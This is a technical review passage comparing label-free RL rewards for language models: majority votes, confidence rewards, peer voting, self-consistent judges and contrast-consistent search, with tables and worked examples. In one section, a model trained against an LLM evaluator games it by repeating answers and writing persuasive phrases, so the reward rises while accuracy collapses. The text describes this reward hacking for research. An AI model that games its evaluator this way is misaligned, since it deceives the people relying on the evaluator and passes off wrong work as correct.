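Wilson and colleagues collected results from papers that trained the same model with both kinds of reward. The last column of the table is the majority-vote gain divided by the gold gain. The first four rows are Shafayat and colleagues' results on MATH-500 at the end of training, which Wilson and colleagues read off a chart. The last two rows average results on GSM8K and MATH-500 and come from the study that introduced self-certainty.

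| Model | Before | Gold reward | Majority-vote reward | Share of gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 78 | 78.5 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.0 | 47.5 | 46.4 | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 52 | 86.5 | 71 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 69% |

The gains behind these percentages differ greatly in size. Gold rewards added 35 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 4 to 6 to the three Instruct models, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Wilson and colleagues also calculate shares of 109% and 111% for TTRL, but warn that these are too high because TTRL trained on the test questions and its gold reference did not.

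Agreement also rises when models are rewarded for correct answers. In Wilson and colleagues' run with gold rewards, the share of samples that matched the majority rose almost as fast as in their majority-vote run. Agreement exceeded accuracy by a steady 9 to 10 percentage points with gold rewards, but the gap grew from 9 to 15 points with majority votes, so the extra agreement in that run was on wrong answers.

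After ten training steps, the model produced at least one correct answer in 64 samples on about the same share of the hardest MATH-500 problems with either reward (pass@64 was 85.5% with gold labels and 86.2% with the majority vote). With gold labels, however, the correct answer was more often the most common one (maj@64 was 59.0%, compared with 54.1%).

### Five rewards over longer runs

He et al. ran the most extensive training experiments. Their standard setup trains Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with 64 questions per step and eight samples per question. They tested each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, averaging over 32 samples per problem.

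At first, training with the majority-vote reward raised accuracy as much as training with gold rewards, or slightly more. He and colleagues tracked single-sample accuracy, so this early rise could come mostly from the model's samples agreeing more often. Later, the model was clearly being rewarded for agreement without correctness, because the reward kept rising while accuracy and the share of rewards that matched the gold reward both fell.

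They compared the majority vote with four confidence rewards, after tuning the settings for each:

| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

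Using a response's probability as the reward favours short responses, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token response gets 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it raises the average. Majority voting uses only the final answers, so it doesn't directly favour short or repetitive responses.

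He and colleagues then tested whether better settings would prevent the decline. With the majority vote, drawing more samples per question made the decline worse. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass (about 270 steps) with eight or fewer. A larger sample makes the vote more reliable in the test-theory sense, but it also pushes the policy more consistently towards the majority answer. Splitting each batch into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, and a penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

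When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. Their evidence supports this for the settings they varied, but Shafayat and colleagues made a different kind of change by training on easier questions, and that run had not collapsed when it ended.

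### Small sets of questions

The number of training questions made a clearer difference than any setting. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO, with 32 questions per step and 600 steps in every run. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions using three random seeds, and training never collapsed with 32 questions and always collapsed with 512.

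Every run processed 19,200 questions, counting repeats. The stable run with 32 questions went through its set 600 times, while the largest, with 16,384, went through its set little more than once, so long repetition evidently does not cause collapse here. The 32-question run was stable partly because it stopped learning. Its samples soon agreed on nearly every answer, which left GRPO with no signal. Its outputs had also moved only about half as far from the original model's as those of the run with 512 questions.

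Training on a small set can still improve accuracy before then. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024. They recommend training on small test sets as a safe use of these rewards.

### Time to collapse as a measure of the model

Models differ widely in how long they train before failing. With the majority-vote reward on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, still had more than 80% of its rewards correct at the end. Larger models didn't last longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and in another pair a 3B model outlasted an 8B one by about 40 steps.

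He and colleagues turned this into a test of which models are worth training with gold rewards. They defined the model collapse step as the step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards match the gold reward. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with gold labels. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with gold rewards.

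The correlation was measured on only seven models. In the fast version, three collapse at steps 14 to 22 and the other four at steps 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. He et al. also say that the test needs no gold labels, but their definition compares each reward with the gold reward. A sudden jump in agreement might serve as a substitute that needs no labels.

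### Learning from wrong answers

To study individual problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem per run, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens, not a majority vote. In 22 runs, the model's greedy answer to the trained problem stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

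They then chose six problems on which the model's most confident sample was usually wrong, trained on each one separately, and tested the model on two other problems. Its greedy answers to both changed from wrong to right, as they had in the first experiment, which used the same two test problems. The most confident sample on those problems was usually right already, so any training that increases confidence might have corrected the greedy answers without the model learning from its mistakes. The result is a clear example of a model getting better at selecting among answers it could already produce, but two hand-picked problems can't show how common this is.

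A third experiment did use the majority vote as the reward. He et al. selected 32 DAPO problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of them. During training, the vote was right on one or two of these problems at a few early steps and on none after step 100, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved.

Almost every label in this experiment was wrong, so the reward penalized right answers to the training problems, yet the model still got better at other problems. A rise in accuracy under majority-vote training, including in the other experiments, is therefore not by itself evidence that the votes were right or that the model learned from the right ones.

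### Other explanations for the gains

Some of the largest gains start from models that were doing worse than they could. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500:

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
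| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

Zuo and colleagues take the smaller gains on hard problems as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to learn from them. The "before" columns also show that the untrained model did hardly better on the easiest problems than on the hardest, and wrote more on the easy ones. It probably often failed to stop or to state its answer in a form the program could read, and training corrected that. A lack of mathematical ability wouldn't explain the similar scores or the longer answers on easy problems.

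A fairer baseline is the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that its developers tuned on labelled data. Under greedy decoding, the base model scores 50.6% on MATH-500 before TTRL and 84.2% after it, while the tuned version scores 83.6%. TTRL is useful because it uses no labels yet matches a model tuned on 3.1 million labelled examples, but this result suggests that much of the ability was already in the base model.

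Other studies also show signs that models are learning to present their answers readably. In Wilson and colleagues' run, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses to training questions had no readable answer before training. Majority-vote and gold rewards both give such responses zero, and in a separate majority-vote run the readable share rose from 67% to 87% by step 10. This may also partly explain why majority-vote and gold updates point in the same direction so early in training. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which trained several models on MATH, reports that three models' scores on one mathematics test rose from 19–25% to 81–85% after majority-vote training. Such a large and uniform jump looks more like a change in how the models present answers than better mathematical ability.

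Changes in format can't explain all of the improvement. In Wilson and colleagues' evaluation, the vote ignores unreadable answers, so maj@64 should depend much less on format than pass@1. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, maj@64 still rose by 8 points, compared with 19 for pass@1. Models that already used the expected format also improved. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, a gain of about five questions out of 30.

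Rewards that carry no information about correctness are a stricter control. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen models also improve with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own training runs, which all used a Qwen model. Random rewards don't push a model in any particular direction on average, so a consistent gain must come from something else in training, such as how clipping treats probable and improbable tokens. A study of majority votes on Qwen therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards, because only the difference between the two runs can come from the votes.

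Results on other model families partly address this problem. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models also improved on MATH-500, but by 1 to 18 points, compared with 20 to 40 for the Qwen2.5 models. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct gained less than a point and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to zero.

Benchmark contamination could also inflate the gains. If a model's pretraining data included a test's questions and answers, the model may know right answers that it rarely gives, and sharpening could make it give them more often without improving its reasoning. Wilson and colleagues checked for overlap with their own training questions, but that check can't detect overlap with the data Qwen's developers used earlier. MATH-500 is at particular risk because its problems have been public since 2021. AIME 2025 is safer for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the model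 dates from 2024. Shafayat and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, but their main comparison averages it with two older competitions.

### Beyond mathematics

There is less evidence from other subjects, partly because majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. GPQA has such answers, and the small gains on it are the main result for science questions. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) mentions a method that extends majority-vote training to questions about images.

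Training on mathematics can also help with code. For one model in *Co-rewarding*, scores on two programming tests rose from 10.0% and 18.5% to 14.0% and 36.4% after majority-vote training on MATH, slightly more than with gold rewards (13.9% and 32.1%). The training included no programming problems, so the majority vote could not have taught the model particular answers to them. Better presentation of answers is again a possible cause.

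Voting on programs themselves is harder, since two correct programs can look different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four confidence rewards and no majority vote. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those from training on a gold reward, which came from running each program on test cases. The benchmark was LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems.

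The confidence rewards did well at first. With the token-entropy reward, accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30, while the gold reward reached 15.4% at step 100. Accuracy later levelled off or declined with all four confidence rewards, and the self-certainty run was down to 9.3% by step 200. When the models could write longer responses, the gold reward was ahead at step 80 both on one attempt (17.9% against 14.7% for the best confidence reward) and on eight (30.8% against 26.9%). So the confidence rewards had not produced a wider range of correct programs either.

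The main failure was that responses became too short, shrinking from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 for the gold reward. Words that mark reasoning became rarer, and repetition increased. The models also lost some correct answers in mathematics, which they had not trained on. With one of the confidence rewards, pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

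Self-certainty declined slowly in He et al.'s mathematics runs but declined the most in Jin et al.'s runs. The model that collapsed in Jin et al.'s runs had stayed stable under He et al.'s majority-vote reward. Both the reward and the subject changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which one made the difference.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether training with the gold reward works better after a period of confidence training. They found no significant improvement over starting from the original model. They advise developers to focus on obtaining checkable rewards, for example by building environments where programs can run, and to use confidence rewards only early in training.

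## Experiments that change what has to agree

When a majority vote uses samples from one model answering one wording of a question, it can reward any mistake that the wording or the model causes. Several groups have therefore varied either the wording or the model, or compared something other than final answers.

Changing what has to agree can remove a source of shared error, so that more of the labels are right, or it can stabilize training, so that the model keeps its early gains for longer. A higher final score could come from either effect, because the majority-vote model it is compared with may already have passed its peak.

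### Two wordings and a disturbed copy

Co-Reward, from the *Co-rewarding* project, has the model answer a question and a paraphrase of it. In the formula that He and colleagues give, a response to the original question earns one point for matching the majority answer to that question and another for matching the majority answer to the paraphrase.

In the restaurant bill example with a wrong majority, five samples give $96, two give the correct $108 and one gives $90. If the paraphrase makes the appetizer harder to overlook, so that most answers to it are $108, the $96 and $108 samples earn one point each and the $90 sample earns none. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are +0.38 for $96 and $108 and −2.65 for $90. The update no longer favours the wrong answer over the right one, but treats them equally. If the model leaves out the appetizer under both wordings, $96 earns two points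 and the other answers none, and the advantages are the same as under the ordinary majority vote.

The paraphrase must also have the same correct answer as the original question. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dual Consensus* that paraphrasing often changes what a question means. Yang and colleagues, who also trained on paraphrases, checked 300 rewrites by the model DeepSeek-R1 and found that all kept the answer. Most rewrites moved the problem into a concrete setting. For example, a question about the asymptotes of a function became one about the temperature of a chemical reaction.

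Du and colleagues avoid paraphrases. Their method keeps the question and disturbs the model:

1. Draw 16 samples from the current policy.
2. Copy the policy and take one training step on the copy that makes its most confident tokens less likely.
3. Draw 16 samples from the copy, then discard it.
4. Score each answer by the harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets, 2·p₀·p₁/(p₀ + p₁), and use the highest-scoring answer as the label.
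5. Give a reward of 1 for matching the label, 0.5 for matching the original majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

In the wrong-majority group, $96 makes up 5/8 of the first set and $108 makes up 2/8. Suppose the copy gives $96 only once in eight samples and $108 five times. The harmonic mean of the two shares is then 0.21 for $96 and 0.36 for $108, so $108 becomes the label. The harmonic mean is low when either share is low, so an answer needs support in both sets.

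Du and colleagues prove that this method picks the right answer where a majority vote fails, but they assume that the training step suppresses the popular wrong answer more than the right one. The step penalizes whatever the model is sure of, whether right or wrong. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if the original and the copy share a strong bias, the method corrects little and can reinforce the error.

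They compared these methods by training three models for two passes through about 14,000 problems from DAPO. The table shows average single-sample accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks. Co-Rewarding-I is the version with paraphrases. Co-Rewarding-II takes its votes from a copy of the model that changes more slowly than the one in training.

| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
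|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Majority vote | 27.8 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| Co-Rewarding-I | 30.6 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| Co-Rewarding-II | 29.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Gold labels | 31.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 |

Training with paraphrases scored 2.8 points higher than majority-vote training for Llama, but almost no higher for the two Qwen models. Part of the Llama gain comes from avoiding a drop on GSM8K, where majority-vote training lowered the score from 76.1% to 71.8% and training with paraphrases raised it to 77.4%. The slower copy did about as well as paraphrases on the Qwen models, although it has little chance of exposing a shared mistake because it changes neither the wording nor the kind of model.

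Dual Consensus did better than majority-vote training on all three models, but most of its advantage doesn't seem to come from the two-stage vote. On five of the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.3% with the full method and 55.5% with majority-vote training. When Du and colleagues replaced the two-stage vote with an ordinary one and kept the rest of the method, the model still averaged 56.0%. The method also leaves the disturbed copy's samples out of the policy update until the model's own samples mostly agree. This mattered more, since including them from the start lowered the score by 2.9 points.

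The result also depends on the size of the disturbing step. A step one third as large gave 55.3%, and a step two thirds larger gave 54.5%, both slightly below the plain majority vote. Someone without gold labels would have no obvious way to find the right size.

### Steps that lead to the answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* introduces a reward called CoVo that looks at the reasoning before the answer. It divides a response into steps and collects the different final answers that the model's samples gave to the question. At each point in the response, it measures how probable each of those answers would be if the model had to answer immediately. Two numbers summarize the result:

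- Consistency is the share of points at which the response's own final answer is the most probable candidate.
- Volatility is how far into the response the last exception occurs.

Suppose a response has five such points and its own answer leads at three of them, so its consistency is 0.6. Its volatility is 0.2 if the two exceptions are the first and second points, but 0.6 if they are the first and fourth. On MATH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct responses tended to settle on their answer early, while incorrect ones took longer.

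CoVo represents each response as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. It adds the vectors of all responses with the same final answer and divides the length of the sum by the number of those responses. Because of this division, an answer gets no direct reward for being common, and a minority answer with steadier reasoning can receive a higher reward than the majority answer.

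Oddly, however, the formula lowers the reward for volatility only when volatility differs between responses with the same answer, because turning all the arrows by the same angle doesn't change the length of their sum. If the responses all waver for equally long, their volatility doesn't reduce the reward.

CoVo could correct a mistake that most samples make late in their reasoning, but not a misconception that is there from the start. If the model leaves out the appetizer in its first line, $96 may be the leading answer at every later point and look perfectly consistent. If all samples give the same answer, there is no competing candidate and consistency is always 1, so a collapsed model would get the highest possible score. A second reward, for exploring less probable reasoning, is meant to prevent this.

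CoVo's measured gains over the majority vote are tiny. The models trained on the questions of a public reasoning dataset without its labels. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 63.6% to 68.2% with CoVo, compared with 67.8% with the majority vote and 67.4% with GRPO and gold labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.0% to 51.2% with CoVo, compared with 51.0% with the majority vote and 51.8% with GRPO and gold labels. CoVo's lead over the majority vote is two problems out of 500 for Qwen and one for Llama, which could easily be chance.

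### A second model casts the vote

Yang and colleagues change which model supplies the majority answer. Their method, Co-RL, trains two models with separate parameters side by side. Each model draws 12 responses to a question, and its majority answer becomes the label for the other model's responses. Each model then takes its own GRPO step.

If A mostly answers $96 and B mostly answers $108, the reward pulls A towards the right answer but also pulls B towards the wrong one. The two-answer calculation for groups of three can be extended to show which pull is stronger. If p_A and p_B are the models' chances of giving the right answer, the expected change in the log-odds of A's right answer is the learning rate times

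√2 · p_A(1 − p_A) · [2V(p_B) − 1]

where V(p) = 3p² − 2p³ is the chance that a vote of three is right. The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. When a model votes for itself, the last factor is 2p_A − 1, so A's own accuracy decides the direction. Here B's accuracy decides it.

Suppose A is right 20% of the time and B 90%. With a learning rate of 1, A's log-odds rise by 0.21 while B's fall by only 0.10. B changes more slowly because its samples rarely disagree with one another, and its votes are more reliable than A's. B therefore lifts A's accuracy above 50% before its own falls below 50%, and both improve from then on.

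Yang and colleagues prove that, for any odd group of three or more, both models end up right if p_A + p_B is above 1 and both end up wrong if it is below 1. In their example, A is right 90% of the time and B 20% on half of the questions, and the figures are reversed on the other half. Training on its own votes would leave each model right on half of the questions. As peers, both would get every question right, because p_A + p_B is always 1.1.

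Training models as peers can also work worse than training them separately. If A answers a question correctly 60% of the time and B 30%, A would learn the right answer from its own votes. With B as its peer, both learn the wrong answer, because their accuracies sum to 0.9, which is less than 1. When the models lean towards different answers, peer voting helps only if the model that is right tends to be more certain. If both lean towards the same wrong answer, their votes reinforce it, as a single model's would.

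The theory treats all wrong answers as the same answer, so it leaves out an advantage of peers. A peer's wrong answer may match none of the model's samples, unlike the model's own majority answer. If B never answers $96, using $96 as the label gives all of B's responses a reward of zero, and GRPO doesn't update B on that question.

The models in these experiments rarely gave the same wrong answer before training. Yang and colleagues drew one answer from each model on 500 MATH problems. Their figures imply that when Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 6% of the time. For two samples from the same Qwen model, it was about 20%. These rates are far lower than those Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice leaderboards, where there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. But pairing models from different developers doesn't always reduce shared errors.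 Qwen2.5-3B and MiniCPM3-4B gave the same wrong answer on 4.4% of all problems, as did two samples from Qwen2.5-3B.

### What peer voting improved

The full version, Co-RL+, pairs a Qwen model with a Llama model and gives one of them paraphrased questions. Yang and colleagues trained for two passes over the harder levels of MATH. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science.

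| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Co-RL+ | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ beat gold labels on all four models, but a peer's votes can't be more accurate than gold labels, so the gold runs probably fell short of what gold labels can achieve. For Qwen2.5-3B, even the plain majority vote did better than gold labels on MATH-500 (66.4% against 64.6%). The majority vote is the more useful baseline, and Co-RL+ beat it by 0.8 to 3.4 points.

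Co-RL uses two models, so Yang and colleagues also ran a comparison with equal resources, in which they trained both models of each pair separately on their own majority votes and allowed every method eight samples per test question. They scored the majority answer among those samples, so a model couldn't gain just by agreeing with itself more often. On three mathematics tests, peer training raised this score by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Pooling the votes of both models gave 66.9% for the smaller pair and 72.3% for the larger one, compared with 64.9% and 69.7% after separate training. Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that changing the voter removes some shared errors.

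The fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 10.1 points, but most of the gain came from GSM8K, where the majority-vote model did surprisingly badly. Its vote over eight samples was right 65.7% of the time, although its single answers had scored 77.9% in the main comparison.

Peer voting had a larger effect on stability. Under majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed late in the run and Llama-3.1-8B declined steadily. By the end, both were about 22 points behind their peer-trained versions on MATH-500. The gap on that test is 2 to 5 points in the main results, which presumably use majority-vote checkpoints saved before the decline. Models that read images show the same pattern. The largest gain over the majority vote, 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, came where majority-vote training had lowered the model's score from 51.9% to 48.0%.

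Yang and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from diversity. At the end of training, the majority answers of two peers agreed on 79.8% of questions when the peers came from the same family, 68.4% when they came from different families, and 60.4% when one of them also saw paraphrases. Lower agreement correlated with a larger gain over the majority vote (0.88 across twelve runs). But the twelve runs cover only three versions of the method on four models, and the versions differ in more than diversity. For example, a partner from another family may be a better teacher.

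A weaker model can still help a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.4% when it trained alongside the 3B version, which also improved. The 7B model averaged only 55.8% when the 3B model was only its teacher, and 54.9% when it trained on its own votes. This fits the theory, in which a peer is most useful if its own answers improve during training.

Two passes are too few to tell whether peers prevent collapse or only delay it, since Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run on the full MATH set also lasted more than two passes before it failed. Two models that both answer "7" to everything would earn the full reward, and peer votes would not push them back toward correct answers.

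Other methods still count the learner's own votes. In RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, several models vote together, and a model's votes count for more when its samples agree more with each other. This helps if the more consistent models are also more accurate, which was not true of GPT-4.1 on GPQA.

### Judges that agree with their own past

Some reward models write a critique of two responses and then pick the better one. Developers use these verdicts to train other models, and normally train the reward models themselves on human preferences. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained such reward models on their own verdicts.

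Each time a comparison comes up in training, the judge gives eight verdicts, scored −1 for the first response and +1 for the second. The method averages them and adds the average of the labels it gave the same comparison earlier. The sign of the sum is the new label. Suppose five verdicts favour the first response and three the second, for an average of −0.25, and the earlier labels were +1, +1 and −1, for an average of +0.33. The sum is positive, so the label favours the second response even though most current verdicts favour the first. Verdicts that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get −1. If the sum is zero, there is no reward. The judge also gets a small bonus when its verdict matches the label and its critique resembles the others it wrote.

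This varies when the judge gives its verdict. It can average out temporary shifts in the verdicts, but it can't remove a bias the judge has had from the start, because the earlier labels share that bias. The memory of earlier labels does protect against sudden collapse. If a judge began to prefer the first response every time, it would get no reward on comparisons where every earlier label had favoured the second.

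Liang and colleagues checked the judges against human preferences. Their training comparisons came from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human judgements, and the share of labels that matched those judgements rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 steps. The gains were smaller on a separate set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the Chatbot Arena preferences and on average over five benchmarks, after four passes through the training data.

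| Judge | Training | Human preferences | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| | Majority vote | 61.8 | 69.5 |
| | ConsistRM | 65.1 | 71.0 |
| | Human labels | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 63.8 | 70.9 |
| | Majority vote | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| | ConsistRM | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| | Human labels | 65.4 | 72.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, however, ConsistRM matched human preferences slightly less often than training on human labels did (54.3% against 55.3%).

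Liang and colleagues still used human labels to remove comparisons on which all eight of the judge's verdicts were already right. This filtering probably had little effect, because GRPO learns little from unanimous verdicts.

Most of the benefit came from the memory. Without it, the 8B judge averaged 70.4%, slightly below its score before training. Without the current verdicts, it averaged 72.3%. The formula then never changes a label once it is set, so the judge in effect trained on labels it had produced before training. Fixed labels also kept training stable in Shafayat and colleagues' mathematics runs. Such labels don't change if the model drifts towards an empty answer, but they also can't improve as the model improves.

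Wrong labels seem to have done little harm. When Liang and colleagues removed every comparison whose label contradicted the human judgement and retrained, the average barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. So ConsistRM's advantage over the majority vote probably comes more from steadier training than from fewer wrong labels.

### A judge that reads the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a model whether each answer was right, rather than comparing answers. They gave this evaluator the problem, the full solution, and then the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was its own evaluator while it trained on GSM8K.

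Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the curve for gold rewards in six trials. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the evaluator by repeating the final answer many times or writing that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Keeping the evaluator's parameters fixed made little difference in the shorter runs. With two other fixed evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy had already begun to fall. A fixed evaluator gives less protection than a fixed label because its output still depends on each new solution, and a misleading solution can make that output wrong.

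Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

The panel's models were about as varied as Yang and colleagues' peers, but their task was to evaluate solutions. A peer in Co-RL solves the problem without seeing the learner's solution, so that solution can't lead it to a wrong label. An evaluator reads the solution, and many language models may tend to approve confident text. Using different models helps only if they don't share the weakness that training exploits.

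He and colleagues report a more hopeful result for self-verification, in which a model checks its own answers. In their experiment, accuracy kept improving without the collapse they saw when they rewarded agreement or confidence. They class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on a property of the task, that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Other rewards in this class take their answers from existing text, such as a reward for predicting the next word correctly. He and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and the failure on GSM8K shows that asking a model to check answers is not enough if persuasive writing can change its verdict.

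### What a few gold labels add

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by showing the evaluator the right answers to some of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run when they gave answers for 10% of the questions, and slipped only slightly when they gave answers for 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions.

They suggest that these questions anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few are enough. Suppose the evaluator can't determine the answer to a question, and a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%. The reward rises by 0.095. If the evaluator instead detects that the answer is wrong and the probability falls from 90% to 0.01%, the reward drops by 9.1. One such question could nearly cancel the reward gained from the phrase on a hundred others. A few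 gold answers might therefore give less protection against such phrases if the reward were simply 0 or 1.

No experiment has compared changing what has to agree with adding a few gold labels on the same model and questions, but separate results suggest that the two have different effects. Dual Consensus, Co-RL+ and ConsistRM scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher on average than the majority vote over two to four passes. On GSM8K, the gold answers didn't noticeably raise the peak score, which was already close to that of full gold training, but they kept the model from losing a gain of about 60 points. GSM8K is easy for this model, and it is unclear whether 1% gold answers would be enough on harder problems, where the evaluator makes more mistakes.

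Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 170 labelled questions to stop majority-vote training near its peak. Anyone who changes what has to agree would want a similar set, at least to choose the size of Du and colleagues' perturbation or to notice when two peers start to fail together. Stopping early requires nothing beyond those labels, whereas Co-RL also requires training a second model.

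## Training for consistency between different questions

A consistency reward can also compare answers to different but logically related questions. In the restaurant example, suppose a model is asked for the bill before the tip, the tip, and the total, and always answers $90, $16 and $108. Each answer would earn the full majority-vote reward, but $90 and $16 don't add up to $108, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

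A model that leaves out the appetizer passes this check because its answers of $80, $16 and $96 add up. Asking about the appetizer would expose the mistake, since the food can't come to $80 if the main courses cost $80 and the appetizer $10. But training could remove the contradiction by teaching the model either to include the appetizer in the bill or to answer that the appetizer was free.

Requiring consistency between different questions rules out many sets of answers that a model could otherwise repeat consistently. Twenty true-or-false statements have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and a model that always repeats any one of them is perfectly self-consistent. If the statements form ten pairs, each a statement and its negation, only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of those sets contain no contradiction. The remaining sets include both the one with every answer right and the one with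 every answer wrong.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues used pairs of this kind in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out, without gold labels, whether a model's internal activations carry information about which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, leaves the model unchanged and trains a probe on its activations. The probe gives a statement a probability p⁺ of being true and its negation a probability p⁻. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

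loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement. The table applies the formula to the statements "The bill comes to $108" and "The bill does not come to $108".

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
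| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups, but identifying which group is true requires outside information.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the two groups can be unrelated to truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions food, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each question, and the probe learned to detect which word had been added.

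### Labels that predict one another

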